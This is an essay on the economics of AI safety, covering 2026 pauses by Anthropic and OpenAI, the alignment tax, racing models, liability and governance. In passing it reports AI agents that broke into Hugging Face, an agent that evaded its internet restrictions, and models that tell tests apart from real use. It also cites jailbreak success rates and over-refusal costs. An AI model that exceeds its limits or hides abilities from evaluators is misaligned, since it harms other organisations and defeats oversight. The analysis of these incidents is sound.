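| August | Anthropic | Some hacking tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks |
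| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Until its safeguards catch up |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop better ones | 14 days |

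OpenAI announced its two-week pause and tighter security after the Hugging Face intrusion, Kahn (2026) reported. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. The wider pause in September came after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That decision may have protected OpenAI's sales as well as the public, since customers might not have wanted an agent that could exceed its instructions and damage their systems.

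Anthropic at first limited access to Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding it back, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between April and June, when Mythos was off general sale for most of the quarter, though it might have grown faster with Mythos on sale. Holding Mythos back may also have reduced later revenue, because Anthropic had a smaller lead when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

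On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. He said the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to NDTV, the prospectus had given a narrower reason, to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and other intellectual property. Preventing theft protects Anthropic's assets as well as the public, so even a company that cared only about profit might accept part of this delay.

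Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and described the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the company had updated both Mythos and Fable on November 9, so it still had new products to sell. The blog Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. Its writer still believes the company moved some part of the schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

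Anthropic loses much less from the 14-day wait. Suppose a new model would make its researchers 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they would do 11.7 days' worth of work with the new one, so they would lose about 2.3 days. In practice they lose even less, because they can still use the new model for safety and security work. The wait is meant to slow a process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls it hopelessly inadequate for that. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

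### Staff, computing power and the alignment tax

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In November it began moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If each of 100 people cost $2m a year (an invented but generous figure), six weeks of their pay would come to $23m, a small fraction of even the lowest estimate above. Anthropic loses more from giving up what they would otherwise have built, since many of those moved earlier had been training new models or making them run more efficiently.

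The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Developers' promises about computing power can be unreliable. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control far more capable AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and former staff said the team had never received close to that much.

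Researchers have measured some parts of the alignment tax more precisely. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous content. In automated tests, attempts to trick Claude into giving forbidden answers succeeded 86% of the time without the screening and 4.4% with it. The screening required 23.7% more computing power and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

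In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer version that added only about 1% to computing costs and refused about one ordinary request in 2,000. For a developer that spends $1bn on answering customers, the added cost would fall from $237m to about $10m. Anthropic sells the product and supplied the figures itself, but they suggest that engineers can remove most of the cost of a safety measure once they have a reason to try.

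Training a model to be safer can still make it worse at other things. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but solved fewer maths and science problems. The loss was larger when the models learned to refuse without thinking than when they learned to reason their way to a safe answer. The study used openly available models and fairly simple safety training, so it may overstate the loss for a leading developer.

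None of these measurements includes the time a developer spends waiting. Screening that adds 1% to computing costs may take months to build, and the developer may not be able to sell the model until the screening works.

### How did investors react?

Investors in Anthropic's IPO had plenty of warning that safety might slow the company down, because the prospectus includes 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They bought shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the price closed at $97.17 on November 19, 2026, the first day of trading on the Nasdaq, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

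On November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose by 15.9% to $106.45. This rise is almost no evidence that investors reward caution. Five weeks earlier, the prospectus had disclosed a training delay of more than a month, so much of the news was old. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy them. The shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few for an event study to establish how they normally move.

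The rise was also too big for the delay to explain. It added about $190bn to Anthropic's value, counting only shares already issued. A loss of $3.5bn from a six-week delay would come to about 26 cents a share, too little to detect in a price that moved by $14.57 in a day.

Investors couldn't have stopped the delay even if they disliked it. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes, and a trust that owns no ordinary stake elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. Shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. The company can withstand that for a while, because it had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale.

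The two companies' pledges to slow down worried some of their start-up customers (Hornstein, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*) more than they worried investors. But Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best way to win customers. If customers are happy with a cheaper model, a developer that slows down may lose little and save a lot on training.

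### Why caution costs more when rivals don't follow

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled what happens if several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and each does best by choosing

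s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

Here n is the number of teams, μ is how widely their capabilities vary, and e is their enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team would be just as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, and 1 if it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams both take full care. With five teams, each chooses a care level of 0.4, where 1 is full care, so the winner has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Every team would prefer that all five took more care, but a team that did so alone would probably lose to a more reckless rival.

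Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous in this model. If every team can see how capable the others are, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its level of care is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.1 and the same enmity of 0.5, the leader's care falls to 0.2.

In the model, the winner takes everything and caution brings no sales. Real developers share a market, and most can lose a month without losing the race. But the basic problem also arises when developers compete for ordinary profits rather than the whole market. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers who increasingly agree they may need to slow down, but who can't do it alone without falling behind.

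Here is an invented example with two developers. A delay by either one saves each of them $2bn in expected losses, because an accident at one would frighten customers of both. A developer that delays loses $1.5bn in sales that nobody else gains. If its rival doesn't delay, another $4.5bn of its sales go to the rival. The first developer's gain or loss is then:

| | The rival delays | The rival doesn't delay |
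|---|---|---|
| The developer delays | +$2.5bn | −$4bn |
| The developer doesn't delay | +$6.5bn | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns more by not delaying. The rival faces the same choice, so neither delays, though both would be $2.5bn better off if both did. But if less than $0.5bn of sales would move to the rival, each developer does better by delaying, even if the other doesn't.

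*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that developers in situations like this are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, gain more when everyone cooperates, and lose more when nobody does. Cooperation is also more likely if a developer loses little by being careful alone and gains little by exploiting a careful rival. In the example, both amounts are smaller when customers rarely switch.

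Outside inspection can build trust, because a developer that can confirm its rival is waiting has less reason to rush. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that openness could make the race worse if it mainly reveals how close the rivals are.

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also favour safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they joined, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Safety could plausibly benefit developers this way, since a few hundred researchers are worth far more to a developer than most customers are. But the evidence is his own account. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier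 Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic pushes rivals to build more powerful AI faster while pushing them to build it more carefully.

### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough, regardless of what its rivals did. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 commits it to delay only if it has a significant lead. Anthropic also publishes safety plans and regular reports on the risks from its models.

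Anthropic's argument was close to the racing model. The company said that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable systems or influence the rules. It also said that some safeguards may be impossible without industry-wide collective action. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) discusses this point.

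Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, replied that AI companies had helped create the race they now blame. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. The criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic, which endorsed a California safety law in 2025. But Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had been promoting a draft federal bill that critics said would override parts of that law. Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

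The new policy resembles the leader's behaviour in the racing model, where care depends on the size of the lead. It therefore protects least when the race is closest and the temptation to skimp on safety is strongest. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is. The old promise didn't depend on Anthropic's lead, but it could have forced the company to stop while a less careful rival overtook it, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it.

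In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own. A month later, the company announced the six-week delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This suggests that a developer can afford a short delay alone, at least if it is growing fast and has plenty of cash. Fortune (2026) had observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model.

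A six-month delay would be a much harder test. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer that waited that long on its own would probably lose any lead it had. Under its February policy, Anthropic could then resume training even if it had not solved the problem that made it stop.

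## Which lessons from drugs, cars and software apply to AI?

AI models can harm people in several ways, so no single industry is a complete guide to AI. A chatbot that gives a patient bad advice does much the same harm as a badly labelled drug, while an agent that breaks into another company's computers is more like a computer worm. The table compares the industries on the features that largely determined how much of the harm the maker paid for.

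| | Drugs | Cars | Software | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can it harm? | Mostly patients | People inside and outside the car | Customers and strangers | Users, customers and strangers |
| How soon does harm show? | Days to decades | Usually at once, though a pattern can take years | Hours to years | At once for many errors, perhaps years for others |
| Can victims trace it? | Rarely, if the illness is common | Often, with an engineer's help | Often not, if an attacker was involved | Often for chatbots, rarely for misuse by others |
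| Can buyers judge safety? | No, they rely on the regulator | Partly, from crash ratings | Rarely | They can test reliability, but not rare dangers |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | Yes | Yes, but owners must bring cars in | Yes, if customers install the patch | Hosted models yes, published weights no |
| Could damages exceed the maker's worth? | Yes, as at Purdue | Rarely, for a large carmaker | Rarely, because licences limit them | Yes, after a catastrophe |

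### Where AI resembles the older industries

Customers are most likely to punish an AI developer if they are the ones it harms. Parents avoided the types of toys that had contained lead, but Facebook's advertisers stayed after its users' data leaked. OpenAI's growth after its agents broke into Hugging Face resembles the Facebook case.

Harm that appears slowly may cost an AI developer even less than it cost Merck. Merck sold Vioxx for five years and paid victims late enough to turn a probable loss into a profit. AI models have much shorter commercial lives. Most of Anthropic's recent revenue came from models less than six months old. If harm took two years to show, perhaps because heavy users gradually became dependent on a model, the developer would already have earned most of the model's lifetime revenue.

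Crash ratings gave carmakers a reason to compete on safety, but AI has no equivalent yet. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, says there are no universal standards for testing AI systems. Testing is also getting harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. An AI model may learn to do this without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which needed software written to recognise an official test.

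A developer can withdraw a hosted model more easily than a manufacturer can withdraw any drug or car, because the model runs on computers the developer controls. Like Waymo, the developer therefore has less reason to delay a recall. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall them, because anyone may have a copy. It therefore can't do what Tysabri's makers did when they saved their drug by suspending sales while they studied the risk. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes how third parties already distribute versions of such models that no longer refuse harmful requests.

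The largest developers can pay for most ordinary accidents. Anthropic was worth about $1.4tn at the end of November 2026, counting only shares already issued. At $9.1m per life, the Transportation Department's 2013 figure, that would cover damages for about 150,000 deaths. A catastrophe could kill far more people, and the company's value would collapse just as the claims arrived. If damages exceed what it can pay, the company is judgment-proof, like Shavell's small company with a nuclear plant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the struggle to survive makes AI start-ups take even less care to prevent such rare disasters, when their care is already below the efficient level.

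Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a market failure. A developer pays for any delay but often not for the harm its AI causes, because that harm can appear late, be hard to trace and be spread over many people. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), added that companies tend to spend too little on safety in markets where products are expensive to develop but cheap to supply. It also acknowledged that a risky release could damage users' trust, and that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking.

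This argument is weaker for everyday errors, which customers notice and may pay to avoid.

### Who pays for a safer model?

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models these everyday errors. One example is a travel agency's chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A single developer supplies a model to several competing companies, and events happen in this order:

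1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each client bargains with the developer over its fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients compete for customers.

A client's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the developer's safety data and k is the client's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data helps a client less than data about its own business. The parameter a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when there is little safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that extra cost.

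Clients spend more on safety than is best for the industry's total profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from competitors. Those sales add to its own profit but not to the industry's. In Tsoy's formulas, lower costs are worth more to the client than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of clients and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five clients and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If β is 1, each client then aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

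That isn't necessarily too much for society. If we also count what consumers gain from the products, the clients in this example aim about 3% too low, or about 9% too high if γ is 0.8. Neither figure includes the harm that accidents do to consumers.

The developer may spend too little on safety training, because the training helps every client but the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a unit of safety data costs the developer $1m and a client $4m, and ρ is 0.5, so that 25 of the developer's units do as much for each client as five of the client's own. There are five clients, and each wants the equivalent of 12 of its own units. When the developer has n units, one more saves the clients about $10m/√n in total, so the industry would gain from extra units until the developer had 100. If bargaining gives the developer half the savings, it stops at 25 units.

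Each client then makes up the difference, so the products are equally safe either way. But the work costs more:

| Developer's safety data | Developer spends | Each client spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 units | $24m | $28m | $164m |
| 100 units | $99m | $8m | $139m |

(The first unit is free because it represents how safe the model is before extra training.) The clients would gain by paying the developer to do more, but they bargain over fees separately, after the developer has spent the money, so the developer can't recover the full value of its work.

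If the clients add no training of their own, the developer's choice determines how safe the products are. The developer may then spend too much or too little on safety, depending partly on its bargaining power.

In the main model, the developer isn't liable for accidents. In an extension, splitting existing liability between the developer and its clients changes only the fees, because the developer charges clients for its share. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it may reduce that spending by making AI less profitable for everyone.

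Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and uses no data from actual companies. Developers in the model don't race to release first, so adding rivals lowers fees without changing safety spending. The model gives a reason to expect that commercial pressure will make chatbots more reliable, but not that it will prevent a disaster.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for clients never reduces safety, though a very strict one may stop them using AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds instead that weak regulation can reduce safety. In the simplest version of its model, a developer raises a product's safety to some level, and a specialist, such as a medical software firm, can raise it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the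 amount it adds.

Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, so safety reaches 0.50 and each earns about 0.19. Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.40, which is less than it already achieves. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.40 alone to sell anything. The developer's profit rises to 0.20, the specialist's falls to 0.04, and safety falls to 0.40.

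Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever the two companies share the revenue. A rule can't backfire if it requires at least the level of safety the product would reach anyway. Rules for both companies can benefit both. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25. They couldn't rely on a private promise to do the same, because the specialist would gain by cutting back once the developer had spent its money. So companies may have a good reason to ask for regulation even if it doesn't hurt their rivals.

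The models give different results because their clients respond differently when the developer cuts back. Tsoy's clients make up the whole shortfall, while the specialist in the other model adds the same 0.25 unless a rule forces it to add more. Each response seems realistic for some risks. A bank can train a chatbot to stop misquoting its interest rates, but it has little reason to train the chatbot not to help a stranger build a weapon. Rules against that kind of danger should therefore apply to the developer.

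### Can companies sell safety?

Some investors hope to make safety profitable by funding companies that sell it. Ralston points out in *How profits can drive AI safety* that people board planes without worrying because flying is so safe, and that the $300bn cybersecurity industry helps businesses trust the internet. He runs a fund that invests in AI safety start-ups, so he gains if others agree. One of the fund's companies, Lucid Computing, lets customers verify where an AI system is running. Another protects small businesses from digital attacks.

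A start-up that sells the same safeguard to 100 companies can spend more on developing it than any one of them could. But Ralston's comparisons only partly support his argument. Airlines became safe while a regulator held them all to minimum standards, and they rarely compete on safety. The cybersecurity industry is large partly because software makers left other people to pay for their products' flaws. In the example based on Tsoy's model, clients similarly pay $4m a unit for safety work because the developer, which can do it for $1m a unit, does too little.

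Safety start-ups will also struggle to sell products that protect people other than the buyer, since the buyer wouldn't bear the harm. Ralston accepts that profit-driven solutions alone probably won't be enough for the most serious dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten humanity's existence. He thinks these dangers require public investment and international cooperation.

### Do safety rules protect developers from rivals?

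A safety rule can stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones, but it can also drive out small companies that are careful. Suppose complying with a rule costs every developer $20m a year. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its annual revenue on compliance, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100m would spend 20%.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading developers are building a "moat" and using safety to justify it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that the developers should not be allowed to form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the developers' calls for a slowdown suspicious, because cheaper Chinese models with published weights were undercutting them.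 Von Thun and Loke still think the companies' concerns about safety are genuine.

Anthropic replies that it has called for regulation for several years. OpenAI points to its decision to pause training of its most advanced models, which slowed it down whether or not it hurt its rivals. These replies are partly convincing. The California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, so it is hard to see as an attempt to hurt start-ups.

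The companies have a weaker answer to complaints about who checks their work. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, says they aren't asking for more oversight from the centre and want to choose their own evaluators instead. In a cautionary case from the toy industry, Congress required independent safety tests for children's products after the lead recalls. The regulator then let Mattel, which had recalled millions of toys, use its own laboratories, while small toymakers complained that outside tests could ruin them.

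A rule may be worth having even if it helps the companies that proposed it. For example, if regulators required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, nobody could publish the weights of the most capable models, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. The rule would hurt some of the leading developers' cheapest competitors, but the danger it addressed would be real.

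### Can Anthropic's structure protect spending on safety?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. In the first worked example, $11m of safety spending was best for profit and $23m was best for society. Directors of such a company could defend spending $23m, but they could probably defend $11m too. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so other people the company might harm can't use this duty to make it spend more.

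Anthropic has stronger protection from its investors because its founders hold a majority of the votes and a trust elects most of its directors. The founders' majority comes from a single special share, and the trust can also remove the directors it elects, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to cut safety spending if the founders and the trust oppose it. The prospectus warns that this structure may lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports.

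They can't make the founders maintain it either. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic as giving control of its board to experts with only a limited financial stake in its success. The trust still chooses most directors, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule it if employees support them. He also thinks the trust looks suited to general corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

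The founders can easily afford to put safety ahead of profit. Each holds about 243 million shares, worth roughly $26bn at the closing price on November 30. If a six-week delay cost the company $3.5bn, each founder would lose about $63m, or a quarter of 1% of that stake. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They may worry more about a rival overtaking them than about losing money.

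Founder control can also shield a company from pressure to become safer. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, which for years opposed shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve such concerns.

Voting rights also don't protect a company from losing its staff or running out of money. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. This showed that a board's formal powers can have little effect when employees and investors oppose it, although the dispute wasn't clearly about safety. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending about $800bn on computing, so it couldn't go long without new sales.

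In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and that November it delayed its next model. It was already a public benefit corporation with a trust, and that structure allowed both decisions. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the trust will have the most power, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. These changes would slow a hostile takeover, but the trustees would still have to decide how much profit to give up for safety.
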